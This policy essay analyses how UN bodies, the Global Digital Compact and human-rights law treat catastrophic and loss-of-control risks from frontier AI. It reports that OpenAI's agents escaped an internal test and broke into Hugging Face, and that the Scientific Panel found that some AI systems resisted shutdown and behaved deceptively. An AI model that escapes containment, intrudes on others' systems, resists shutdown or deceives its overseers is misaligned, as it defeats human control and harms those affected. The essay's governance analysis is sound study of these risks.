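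The UN AI Advisory Body called this a strong, balanced sample, and it was balanced in some respects, with 175 respondents from the UN's Western group of countries, 173 from elsewhere, and a similar share of women in each half. But it was not a random sample of AI experts. The organizers started with people they knew, and the published method doesn't say how many they invited, so the response rate can't be calculated. People a UN office would consult about AI may well think more about disinformation or inequality than engineers at frontier laboratories do. The 42% therefore describes the people who answered and can't safely be applied to the whole field.

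Comparisons between items are more reliable, because the same people rated all of them. Asked about the following 18 months, these respondents were clearly more worried about disinformation than about loss of control. But that period ended in November 2025, so someone who expected dangerous autonomous systems by 2030 could honestly have answered "slightly concerned". A concern rating also doesn't separate probability from severity, so a respondent who saw a small chance of an enormous disaster had to express both judgements in one number.

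A survey with a longer horizon had more alarming results. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the views of 272 experts, gathered by the Delphi method, in which participants normally see the group's answers and can revise their own. The experts judged that, on current trends, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Both surveys could be accurate because they asked very different questions, but the Pulse Check is poor evidence that experts dismiss catastrophic risk.

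It also offers some evidence that worry about AI escaping control is not limited to Westerners. Respondents from outside the Western group gave unintended autonomous actions an average rating of 3.28, compared with 2.95 from those within it, the second-widest gap of the 14. Given the sample, this difference might not hold elsewhere.

### Seven recommendations, but no agency

The final report has seven recommendations:

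1. an independent international scientific panel on AI
2. a twice-yearly policy dialogue on AI governance
3. an exchange for AI standards
4. a network of centres to build countries' AI capacity
5. a global fund for AI
6. a global framework for AI training data
7. a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) notes that governments took up the first two in the Global Digital Compact. These became the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

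A few details bear on frontier AI. The panel could issue special reports on new risks, and governments could use the dialogue to voluntarily share information about AI incidents that overwhelmed their own agencies. Members also suggested that the AI office's early work on the dialogue cover risk thresholds and safety frameworks. But none of the seven recommendations includes the emergency capacity or off-switches from the interim report, and none would let anyone inspect a laboratory or halt a training run.

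Guterres had welcomed the idea of an international AI agency in 2023, but the Advisory Body's members decided against recommending one for the time being. They wrote that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that states had little interest in an expensive new organization. Some of those they consulted thought states would first need to accept treaty obligations that an agency could enforce. Members also wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within a year.

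Members also doubted that the usual model, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would fit AI. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully in return for guarantees that they won't turn it into weapons. Nuclear energy depends on particular materials and processes, which states largely control, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide. Members expected AI weapons to be cheap and easy to hide. This argument is good for AI in general but weaker for frontier AI. In a footnote, members observed that the most advanced systems were getting more expensive, even as the cost of any given system fell, and were arguably the most important to control. Very expensive systems that few companies can build should be easier to find than cheap AI weapons.

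Members named three developments that could justify reconsidering an agency:

- the prospect that someone would develop uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems
- the deployment of AI systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state
- signs that "superintelligence" was emerging, which they did not see in the systems of 2024

If states did create an agency, it could set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify compliance and coordinate emergency responses. It could also monitor systems that might threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights, a task that covers both framings. The body's members warned that if governments waited for a threat to emerge, any response might come too late. In the interim, they proposed a "watching brief", in which experts would keep looking for signs of trouble. Member states would decide whether to go further.

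### Critics on both sides

Human rights advocates found the duties too vague. In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, Kaye (2024), a law professor and former UN expert on free expression, praised members for anchoring AI governance in international law. He was surprised that they never mentioned OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, and noted that they had not cited the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out what states and companies should do about harm that businesses cause. He wanted members to pick specific harms, such as election disinformation, and show which rules and institutions applied. He welcomed their focus on present dangers in a debate that others had framed around "science-fiction, civilization-ending tools".

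Members acted on part of what Kaye had asked for. In the final report they cited the Guiding Principles and named OHCHR as one of several UN bodies that could lend staff to the AI office, but this was well short of the central role he had wanted for it. He had also wondered why members had ignored competition law when they were so worried about concentrated power. They answered, in effect, that competition policy was a matter for national and regional authorities.

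Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) argues that the final report was weaker than the interim one. The organization, which works on human rights and digital policy, objected that the body's members had moved from common rules based on human rights standards towards cooperation in general. It feared that a central office in New York would be less open to outside groups than the UN's existing scattered forums. It also wanted the UN to build its capacity for monitoring risks and aligning standards before expanding access to AI. Someone worried about loss of control over AI could endorse that order of priorities without caring much about the organization's other concerns.

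A commentary in Asia Times objected to descriptions of AI as evolving of its own accord, because they shift responsibility away from the people who design it. That is a fair warning about careless language, but a company can be fully responsible for an agent that nobody told to misbehave. OpenAI's agents acted autonomously when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but that gave the company no obvious excuse.

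Critics focused on frontier risk mainly complain that members identified a grave danger in 2023 but proposed very little to deal with it in 2024. The two reports support this complaint. The 2024 chapter on risks no longer mentioned the existential threat, the classification of risks had no entry for loss of control, and the survey looked only 18 months ahead. Members explained that they had asked themselves whether to be pragmatic or ambitious and had resolved to be both, but on frontier risk they were mostly pragmatic.

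If anything displaced frontier risk between the two reports, development is at least as likely as human rights to have done so, along with members' sense of what governments would accept. Three of the final report's seven recommendations (the capacity network, the fund and the data framework) mainly concern who gets to build and benefit from AI, and rights groups were also disappointed with the report.

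### Whether the events of 2026 meet the test

Whether the first condition has been met depends on what "prospect" means. If it means a bare possibility, members had already accepted that in December 2023, when they wrote that they could not rule out rogue AI. If it requires proof that people have lost control and cannot regain it, the Hugging Face break-in does not meet the condition. A reasonable reading between these two would require credible scientific evidence that such systems may be coming. Members' warning about waiting too long supports this reading.

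On that reading, the condition was met by July 2026. The news outlet Rudaw reported that the Scientific Panel had found no scientific guarantee that AI would remain under human control, and had found that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. According to Le Poidevin, the Panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, spoke of "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour" and said that AI's capabilities were outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. In a United Nations announcement of the Panel's report, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy and a former member of the Advisory Body, called the realities it described "impossible to set aside", though he did not call for an agency there.

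The Hugging Face case does not satisfy the condition about untraceable systems, because investigators could link the agents to OpenAI. The condition about superintelligence is close to unusable, since members did not define the word or say who should decide when the signs were strong enough. Governments could therefore argue indefinitely about whether it had been met.

Members offered the three conditions as alternatives, so meeting one is enough to reopen the question. But their reasons for holding back in 2024 were partly political, and the political reasons have changed much less. States still have no treaty obligations on frontier AI for an agency to verify, and the United States spoke against new global structures at the Security Council in September 2026.

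## What the Global Digital Compact says about catastrophic risk

On 22 September 2024, governments adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on reforming international cooperation. At the start of the Pact, world leaders warned of "rising catastrophic and existential risks". The main provisions on AI are in an annex, the Global Digital Compact, in which governments took up two of the Advisory Body's recommendations. The Compact does not mention catastrophic risk, existential risk, loss of control or frontier AI.

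### Negotiation and legal status

Guterres called for a digital compact in 2021, and the UN ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia ran the negotiations. According to *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024), a presentation by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, more than 5,000 people took part in 15 meetings from February 2023, and over 400 written contributions came in. AI was only one of the compact's five objectives. The others covered internet access and skills, the digital economy, safety and human rights online, and data.

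In July and August 2024 the ambassadors tried to finalize the text through a silence procedure, in which a draft counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. States objected both times. On the day of adoption, Russia's representative complained that governments had not reached the advance consensus on the Pact that the Assembly had required, according to the UN General Assembly's verbatim record. PINA, a Pacific news agency, reported that Russia, Iran, North Korea and Syria were among the states behind a last-minute amendment against intervention in matters of national sovereignty. The Assembly decided not to act on the amendment and adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote, as resolution 79/1.

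Resolution 79/1 is soft law, so "we commit" in the Compact is a political promise. States also agreed to respect national policies and priorities in carrying out the Compact. But the Assembly can direct the UN's own institutions, so its instructions on setting up new bodies had more practical force than its statements about how states should govern AI.

In *Global Digital Compact*, Gill (2024) called the Compact's AI part the first truly universal agreement on governing AI internationally. This is generous, since the UN General Assembly had already adopted two AI resolutions without a vote that year.

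### The AI objective, paragraph by paragraph

The AI objective has 14 paragraphs. Most of the wording was already in the July draft, United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024).

| Paragraphs, in order | What states agreed | Words for danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A balanced, inclusive and "risk-based" approach, with equal representation of all countries | Risk, with no hazard named |
| 2 | To assess and address AI's impact, opportunities and risks urgently | Risks to sustainable development and to people's wellbeing and rights |
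| 3 | To share benefits and mitigate risks in full respect of international law, including human rights law | Risks, with no hazard named |
| 4 | To govern AI in the public interest and help developing countries build capacity | "Potential negative impacts" on jobs and the environment |
| 5 | That the UN has an important role | None |
| 6 | To assess AI's future directions, share good practice, build capacity and promote "robust human oversight" | None |
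| 7 and 8 | To create the scientific panel and the global dialogue, and negotiate their terms | The panel's assessments of impact, risk and opportunity |
| 9 | To call for standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights | Safety, undefined |
| 10 | To promote AI that preserves linguistic and cultural diversity | "Safe, secure and trustworthy", undefined |
| 11 to 14 | To increase training, data, computing power and investment, especially for developing countries | None |

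In the Compact, human rights are among the things AI might damage, and they also limit what governments may do to reduce the damage. States did not, however, repeat the call in resolution 78/265 to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Global Partners Digital had wanted them to build on that resolution, and in its *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024) it asked for risk assessment methods grounded in human rights law.

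The Global Digital Compact's AI objective comes closest to addressing loss of control when it mentions "robust human oversight." In UN texts on rights, human oversight often means that an official can review an automated decision about someone's benefits or visa. The Compact's wording is not limited to decisions like these, so a government could cite it when requiring developers to show that they can shut a model down. But states promised only to "promote" oversight and did not say how anyone would test it.

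Outside the AI objective, states also recognized "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known" in the introduction. This could refer to human extinction, or simply to risks that many people face. In the principles, they called for a responsible approach to emerging technologies from "pre-design" to decommissioning, with effective human oversight. Unlike the call to stop in resolution 78/265, this principle clearly covers development and testing. It would apply to the hypothetical training run that might kill a million people, but it would not require the company to stop.

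### What the Pact adds

In the opening of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), leaders attributed many of the rising catastrophic and existential risks to "the choices we make", but did not list the risks. An earlier version of this passage, which appears in The Youth Cafe's *Pact for the Future*, included "the adverse impacts of technology" in a list of causes of suffering. The list came just before a warning that humanity faced potentially catastrophic and existential risks, but the passage did not attribute those risks to technology. Negotiators dropped the list, which contained the only reference to technology's harms near the warning. In the adopted version, the next paragraph mentions technology only as something that could help deliver a better future.

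Elsewhere in the Pact, states wrote that nuclear war could pose an existential threat to humanity. They also agreed to improve how they anticipate, prevent and prepare for biological risks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. This is a short but complete statement of catastrophic-risk framing, and it shows that negotiators could agree on such language when they wanted to. They wrote nothing similar about an accident with advanced AI. Their examples of risks from science and technology emphasized widening divides, discrimination and damage to human rights.

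The Pact deals with military AI separately, because the Compact applies only to "the non-military domain". Under Action 27, states agreed to:

- advance talks on lethal autonomous weapons "with urgency", with the aim of developing an instrument of some kind
- keep assessing the risks and opportunities of military AI throughout its life cycle
- receive further reports from the Secretary-General on new technologies and international security

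Neither the Compact nor Action 27 mentions loss of control. The title of Action 27 refers to the risks of "misuse" of new technologies, which leaves out systems that nobody is misusing. The division between civilian and military AI also fits general-purpose models poorly. The Compact would apply if a company's agent escaped from its laboratory, but Action 27 would apply if a defence ministry were running the same model.

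Action 54 of the Pact could also apply after a disaster. It concerns "complex global shocks", which states defined as events with severe consequences for a significant proportion of countries and the world's population, across several sectors. A catastrophe involving AI could easily fit this definition. But states only asked the Secretary-General to consider how the UN could respond better to such shocks within its existing authority, and did not ask anyone to prevent them.

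### How the drafts changed

Frontier risk was most prominent in the first version of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), the zero draft of 1 April. Its AI objective opened with the sentence about new risks for humanity. The proposed scientific panel would have reported every six months and provided "early warning" where necessary. Government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, would have joined an annual dialogue. The dialogue's tasks would have included promoting safety standards from the AI Safety Summits, which the United Kingdom began in 2023.

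Human rights were prominent too. One principle was headed "Human rights-based", and the draft included a request that the Secretary-General propose a UN advisory service on digital human rights. The South Centre (2024), an organization of developing countries, summed up the new material as human-rights-based governance of data and AI, together with faster development cooperation.

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank, wanted the Compact to include more on advanced AI. *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI* (SebastianSchmidt, 2024) summarizes the institute's response, in which it asked states to distinguish advanced from narrow AI and to agree on red lines beyond which risks would be unacceptable. The Compact includes neither proposal.

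The ambassadors revised the text three times by mid-July:

- **15 May.** In revision 1 of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), they cut the early warning, the six-monthly schedule and the reference to the summits. They moved the sentence about risks for humanity to the introduction and added the "risk-based approach". They also proposed an annual contact group of officials responsible for AI safety and governance.
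- **26 June.** In revision 2 of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), they replaced the contact group with an annual dialogue among member states. They limited the passage on safe AI to non-military systems and added "robust human oversight".
- **11 July.** In revision 3, they extended the non-military limit to the whole Compact. They removed a promise to support "safety standards as well as risk management", the panel's annual reports and its use of horizon-scanning, which means looking for early signs of new dangers. The dialogue no longer had to be annual.

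One change in the June draft looks like human-rights framing crowding out catastrophic-risk framing. In the May draft, states were to address the risks of AI to "all societies and individuals". The June draft changed this to risks to sustainable development and to the wellbeing and rights of individuals. A disaster that destroyed whole societies would violate many individual rights, but the May wording covered it far more directly.

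That explanation fits the rest of the drafting history poorly, because the human rights provisions also got weaker. Under the April draft, states would have requested a proposal to establish the advisory service. Under the July draft, they merely acknowledged OHCHR's efforts to provide one within existing and voluntary resources. The Human Rights Council's role in "tracking progress" became a more general role "within its existing mandate". In *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, Surasky (2024) thought this last phrase was meant to stop anyone from using the Compact to expand the Council's mandate. He quoted another critic, who called the July human rights section "a gift to any country that seeks to evade its human rights obligations". Civil society groups also raised concerns in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024).

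The commitments on development also became weaker. The April and May drafts included a fund for AI with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025. The July text replaced this with an invitation to the Secretary-General to develop financing options. Safety, rights and development all lost some of their most specific commitments, which suggests that many governments were simply reluctant to commit themselves.

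### Who asked for the changes

There is some second-hand evidence of what states objected to. In DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), the internet policy scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter wrote that more than ten states, including the EU's members, the United States, Russia and the G77 group of developing countries, had broken the silence on revision 3. Western states criticised the draft's plans for data governance, AI and follow-up, which would create new institutions and processes, and its weak support for the UN's existing forum on internet governance. Surasky reported that states reopened the paragraphs on AI governance, but also described a clash between the United States and China and differences within the G77.

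Human rights were a more explicit issue in August. According to DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024), Russia and some G77 members, including India, Eritrea and Iran, broke the silence on revision 4, mainly criticizing its references to human rights and its condemnation of internet shutdowns. These states were trying to reduce the rights language, and the account does not indicate that they wanted more on frontier AI instead.

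The reasons for the earlier cuts can only be inferred. Resentment at being left out is a plausible explanation for the loss of the reference to the summits, since many developing countries had no seat at the first AI Safety Summit and the reference disappeared in the same revision that introduced "full and equal participation of all countries". The non-military limit probably came from resolution 78/265, where the United States and others had already agreed to it. The removal of early warning might reflect doubts about frontier risk or, equally, a wish to leave the panel's duties for later negotiations. Neither Kleinwächter nor Surasky identified a state that asked for that cut.

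### Exclusion or room for later

The case that the Compact left out frontier risk rests largely on this drafting history. States dropped draft wording on early warning and AI safety officials. Anyone who wanted a commitment on loss of control then had to look elsewhere. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* describes a 2026 proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group for a separate "Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks", due for launch in Geneva on 6 July, the day the Global Dialogue opened there. A separate compact would have been less necessary if the Global Digital Compact had dealt with these risks.

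Early guidance on carrying out the 2024 Compact also emphasized problems other than catastrophic risk. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) lists three challenges, the first two being the unequal distribution of AI's benefits and who controls its infrastructure. Governments could make progress on either without making a frontier model any safer.

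The case that the Compact left room for frontier risk rests on its general wording. States promised to assess the "future directions and implications" of AI, and they asked the Scientific Panel to assess risk without excluding any kind. Loss of control fits within both. The panel reported on it in July 2026 without needing an amendment to the Compact. If the Compact had listed approved risks in 2024, the list might even have hindered the panel, since diplomats could have left loss of control off it.

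The Panel's report is good evidence that the Compact did not exclude frontier risk from the UN's scientific work. But governments had made no promise about what they would do if the scientists found something alarming. The Compact sets no threshold for action and requires nobody to inspect a laboratory or coordinate an emergency response. Even the early warning proposed in the zero draft would not have obliged states to act, though it would have given the Panel an explicit reason to issue warnings between its regular reports.

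### The 2027 review

States can return to these omissions at a high-level review of the Compact during the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The zero draft had proposed a review every two years, starting in the 80th session, so the first would have been held by September 2026. Under the later timetable, the Secretary-General reports on progress during the current 81st session, and two co-facilitators lead talks on how to organize the review.

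The plans for the review do not mention frontier AI or loss of control. States agreed to measure progress against the Compact's objectives and to identify "emerging opportunities and challenges". Loss of control could come up as an emerging challenge, and a government can ask to put it on the agenda during the talks on the meeting's format. If no government does, the review may mostly measure progress on what states promised in 2024, such as internet access, skills and capacity-building.

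## Does the right to life oblige states to prevent an AI catastrophe?

Nothing in the Global Digital Compact or the General Assembly's resolutions legally obliges a government to act on frontier AI. Defenders of the human-rights framing can point to older and stronger law. If the right to life already requires states to prevent an AI catastrophe, they don't need a new treaty to create the duty. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

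1. States must protect life against foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies.
2. Frontier AI poses such a threat.
3. Reasonable measures would reduce the threat.
4. Therefore, states that host frontier developers must regulate them now.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the Hong Kong law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, makes the main scholarly case that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI before anyone can prove the danger. The paper accepts that scientists disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. Its argument rests on the precautionary principle from environmental law, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventing serious or irreversible harm. The paper treats this as a general principle of international law.

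### The duty to protect life from private companies

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives every human being a right to life, requires the law to protect it, and forbids arbitrary deprivation of life. The most authoritative interpretation is the Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018.

The Committee wrote that states must protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private persons and entities. The standard is due diligence, which means that states must make reasonable efforts but need not guarantee a result or take on a disproportionate burden. They must continuously supervise private bodies whose work could kill people, such as transport companies and hospitals. The duty also covers activities on a state's territory that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the lives of people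 abroad.

According to the Committee, a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. In the hypothetical case of the training run that might kill a million people, a court could therefore examine what the state had done about the danger without first finding a victim.

The duty also covers general conditions that threaten life, such as industrial accidents, pollution and disease. The Committee told states to prepare disaster plans where necessary, and its examples of disasters include radioactive accidents and "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". If an AI agent cut off power to hospitals, the event would fit the description of a cyberattack fairly well, whether or not a person had told the agent to do it.

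The Committee used stronger language about weapons of mass destruction. States must take "all necessary measures" to stop them spreading, including to non-state actors, and must guard against their accidental use. The Committee tied these duties to states' existing international obligations rather than creating a new ban. Still, if a government learned that a company's model could guide a terrorist through making a biological weapon, it would struggle to reconcile doing nothing with this passage. Applying the right to life to this kind of misuse of frontier AI therefore requires very little new legal interpretation.

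It is harder to derive a duty to prevent loss of control over AI from the right to life. The Committee's closest passage concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The Committee says states should not develop such weapons and put them into operation until someone has established that their use would comply with the right to life and other international law. Its reasons were that these weapons lack human compassion and judgment and that responsibility for their use is unclear. Neither reason concerns a civilian system escaping its developers' control, so they do not directly support extending the rule to frontier models, which would require developers to demonstrate safety in advance. Human Rights Watch notes that states have mostly relied on the laws of war even when discussing autonomous weapons.

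Sancin, an international lawyer who introduced a Slovenian research project on AI and the right to life, describes the content of that right as well defined, which is true of its central cases. The law is much less settled on what a state owes people when specialists still disagree about the danger, and many of the relevant rulings come from Europe.

### How the European Court decides whether a threat is serious enough

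The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 2 protects life. Its judgments bind the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but not the United States or China. The Human Rights Committee cited several of these judgments in its general comment.

*Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, wounded him and shot his father dead. The family argued that the police should have prevented this. The Court asked whether the police knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person, and decided that the family had not shown this. The test works well for death threats but badly for frontier AI, because nobody can identify the people a future system might kill.

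The Court has not always required an identifiable victim. In *Maiorano v. Italy* (2009), it found against Italy after a convicted murderer on day release killed two women. The authorities could not have known whom he would attack, but they had good reason to know he was dangerous.

In cases about dangerous activities, the Court also focuses on the source of the danger. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived next to it. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The Court held that states must regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of such activities. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), it applied the duty to protect life to mudslides that hit a town after officials had failed to repair its defences. Druzin and colleagues take this to mean that a threat need not come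 from a person, so the duty would extend to a rogue AI system.

An AI laboratory is more like the rubbish tip in Öneryıldız v. Turkey than the teacher in Osman v. United Kingdom, because officials can find it, inspect it and impose conditions on it without knowing who would be hurt if something went wrong. But even for dangerous activities, the European Court of Human Rights requires a "real and imminent" risk, meaning one that is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and close in space and time.

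The most helpful ruling on uncertain science is the European Court of Human Rights' *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). For decades, criminal groups, businesses and individuals had illegally dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste around Naples and Caserta, an area of about 2.9 million people. Italy argued that nobody had proved the pollution caused any particular applicant's illness. The judges did not require such proof. They reasoned that investigating the risk was an important part of the state's duty, so Italy could not use its own failure to investigate as evidence that it had no duty. Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*, thought the judgment stood out for its focus on the right to life.

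This reasoning applies well to frontier AI. A government that never inspects AI laboratories or asks for test results would have a weak defence if it argued that there was little evidence of risk.

However, the uncertainty in Italy was narrower than it is with frontier AI, where specialists also disagree about the general danger. The precise effect of the pollution on individual people was uncertain, but the government did not seem to dispute that dioxins and heavy metals endanger health. Officials had known about the dumping since at least the early 1990s, and in 1996 a parliamentary commission reported rising cancer rates. In 2011, the US Navy took precautions for its own personnel in the area.

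### Whether the AI threat is foreseeable, immediate and probable

Foreseeability is the easiest of these requirements to meet. The United Kingdom's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the General Assembly in September 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2026, Türk gave the warning that Katanich reported in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (2026), and the Security Council met to discuss frontier AI. The United States and China sit on the Council, so neither can now claim it was not warned.

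However, a warning does not make every outcome foreseeable. An attack by AI agents on a power grid would be a modest step beyond what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026. Predicting human extinction requires further assumptions about what future systems will be able to do and why people would fail to stop them. The right-to-life argument is therefore strongest for catastrophes that resemble disasters governments already prepare for, and weakest for the ones that worry some AI researchers most.

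Immediacy is a harder question. Druzin and colleagues point out that the Human Rights Committee referred to foreseeable threats, not imminent ones. They also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Committee considered the danger that rising seas would pose to Torres Strait Islanders within 10 to 15 years. But the majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders or, if necessary, relocate them. The case shows that the Committee can consider a distant threat, but it also allows governments to argue that they still have time to act.

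The defence would be weaker for AI if dangerous systems were two years away rather than 20. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and states also need time to hire inspectors and develop tests. Yuval Shany, lead author of the general comment, said that states had to deal with the causes of a violation and could not wait until the last minute. This supports preparing early but does not establish how early.

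The biggest obstacle is showing that a catastrophe is probable enough. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), people living near a nuclear power station objected to the renewal of its licence. Their case concerned access to a court rather than the right to life, but they lost because they had not shown that the plant exposed them personally to a serious, specific and imminent danger. Reactor accidents are unlikely, but engineers understand fairly well how one could happen. Someone trying to prove that a future AI system is dangerous would usually have less evidence than the plant's neighbours did.

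Druzin and colleagues would answer that precaution removes the need for such proof. There are stronger and weaker versions of this answer:

- In the strongest, developers would have to prove their systems safe before selling them. The article's authors favour this but accept that it lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held in 2010 that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the river treaty before it.
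- In a more moderate version, states must act against grave but uncertain threats, without any change in who has to prove what. The Human Rights Committee and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights have both linked precaution to the right to life, but they were writing about the environment.
- In the weakest, precaution permits a state to act. Judges at the World Trade Organization have accepted that governments may rely in good faith on a qualified minority of scientists when protecting health.

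The weakest version has the best legal support. A government that restricted a frontier developer on contested evidence could defend itself reasonably well, but one that did not would not necessarily be breaking the law. Extending the moderate version from the environment to AI is a sensible proposal for how the law should develop, but it goes further than the rulings it is based on.

Making developers prove safety before a sale also has a practical problem. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, so a check at the point of sale would have come too late.

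### What the climate rulings add

Climate litigation is the closest precedent, because judges have had to decide what states owe people when private activity creates a global danger that lies partly in the future.

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), four older women and an association complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little about global warming. The Court does not let people sue on behalf of the general public unless the problem affects them directly, and this rule is hard to apply when a problem affects everyone. The judges decided that an individual must show a high intensity of exposure to climate harm and a pressing need for personal protection.

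All four women failed this test. The judges accepted that heatwaves had made life harder for them, but thought they could adapt by reasonable means. One had asthma but said she had never seen a doctor about heatwaves.

The judges allowed the association to proceed on behalf of its members, recognizing that collective action may be the only way to represent people who will suffer most from climate change but have little political influence now. They ruled in its favor, finding a violation of the right to private and family life by sixteen votes to one, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024). They did not decide whether the right to life applied, calling it "more questionable" whether the consequences were life-threatening enough.

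Someone complaining about frontier AI would probably do worse, because extinction would threaten everyone alike and no one could easily claim unusually high exposure. An association would face a different problem, because in *Cannavacciuolo* the Court limited its generous rule on associations to climate change and turned away the associations that had applied. These rules determine only who can bring a case, so a state could neglect its duty to protect life without anyone being able to take it to the European Court.

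The judges also relaxed the imminence requirement for climate change, reasoning that its effects risked being inevitable and irreversible. An AI catastrophe might be irreversible, but no scientific body has found it to be inevitable.

In its July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice considered climate change in terms of states' duties to one another. It confirmed that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, requires them to prevent significant harm to the environment. States must also regulate private actors, according to Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations*. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but they carry great weight.

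Under the ICJ's account of due diligence, a state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent harm, but it does not have to succeed. Due diligence includes assessing risks, taking precautionary measures if necessary, following relevant science and international standards, and notifying and consulting other states. The more probable and serious the harm, the more the state must do. More capable states must also do more, so the United States and China would have to do more about frontier AI than a country without any frontier developers.

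This resembles the severity-first method that Gasiola and colleagues favour for the EU AI Act. A very severe harm can call for some care even when it is unlikely. That principle suits frontier AI better than the European Court of Human Rights' requirement that a danger be ascertainable and imminent.

But the ICJ described the standard for climate change as "stringent" partly because the risk was "indisputably established". The risk of losing control of AI is currently still disputed. The Scientific Panel found no guarantee that people would keep control of AI, but it did not find that they would lose it.

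The duty the ICJ described also concerns the environment, and an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down is not obviously environmental harm. A lawyer could rely instead on one of the older rulings behind that duty, the *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949. In that case, brought after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. That principle is broad enough to cover AI, but the state would have to know about the danger, and it would owe the duty to other states rather than to the people at risk.

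| | Climate change | Frontier AI | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | Largely private activity, which states can regulate | Largely private companies, which states can regulate | Yes |
| Reach | Crosses borders and may be irreversible | Could cross borders and be irreversible | Yes |
| Who contributes | Every state, to very different degrees | Mostly companies in two countries | AI is simpler, since responsibility is easier to trace |
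| Evidence | Broad scientific agreement on causes and effects | Tests, near misses and disputed forecasts | No |
| Harm so far | Heatwaves have caused tens of thousands of early deaths in Europe since 2000 | Smaller incidents, but no catastrophe | No |
| People most at risk | Older people and small island populations, for example | Varies with the disaster; everyone, in the case of extinction | Only in part |
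| Remedy | Cut emissions to meet an agreed temperature goal | No agreed measure of a safe system | Only in part |
| Existing law | Several climate treaties | No treaty with specific duties on catastrophic AI risk | No |

The climate rulings are therefore a good guide to the kind of effort states owe, but they offer less support for a strict standard. They also depended on decades of scientific work and treaty-making, which frontier AI lacks.

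### Reasonable measures and who chooses them

A state could not easily claim that it had no way to act. The EU's AI Act already covers general-purpose models. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm and to take reasonable care to prevent it, though the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Both use ordinary regulatory methods, similar to those the European Court of Human Rights expects states to apply to dangerous sites such as rubbish tips.

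It is less certain that such measures would work. Testing and access controls should make misuse harder. For loss of control, Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no technical way to ensure that an AI system respects human life. They suggest that states would then have to ask whether AI programmes were compatible with the right to life at all. A state might reply that it need not take measures that don't work. But stopping the programmes would still be an option, so the dispute would then be about whether the danger justified stopping them.

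Courts are reluctant to tell governments which measures to use to protect life. The European Court of Human Rights generally leaves that choice to the state, especially in difficult social and technical areas. A state that fails to use one measure may still fulfil its duty through another. The United States could therefore choose licensing, compulsory testing, liability rules or some combination of them, and a human rights court would be unlikely to insist on a particular one.

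That discretion has limits. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the judges reviewed Italy's response and found it slow and fragmented. Its main law on the problem, from 2013, covered only farmland and irrigation water. By March 2019, the authorities had finished cleaning up only about 3% of the region's sites listed for decontamination. The judges gave Italy two years from the date the judgment became final to introduce a comprehensive strategy, independent monitoring and a public information platform. If the same standard applied to frontier AI, voluntary promises that nobody checked would be hard to defend.

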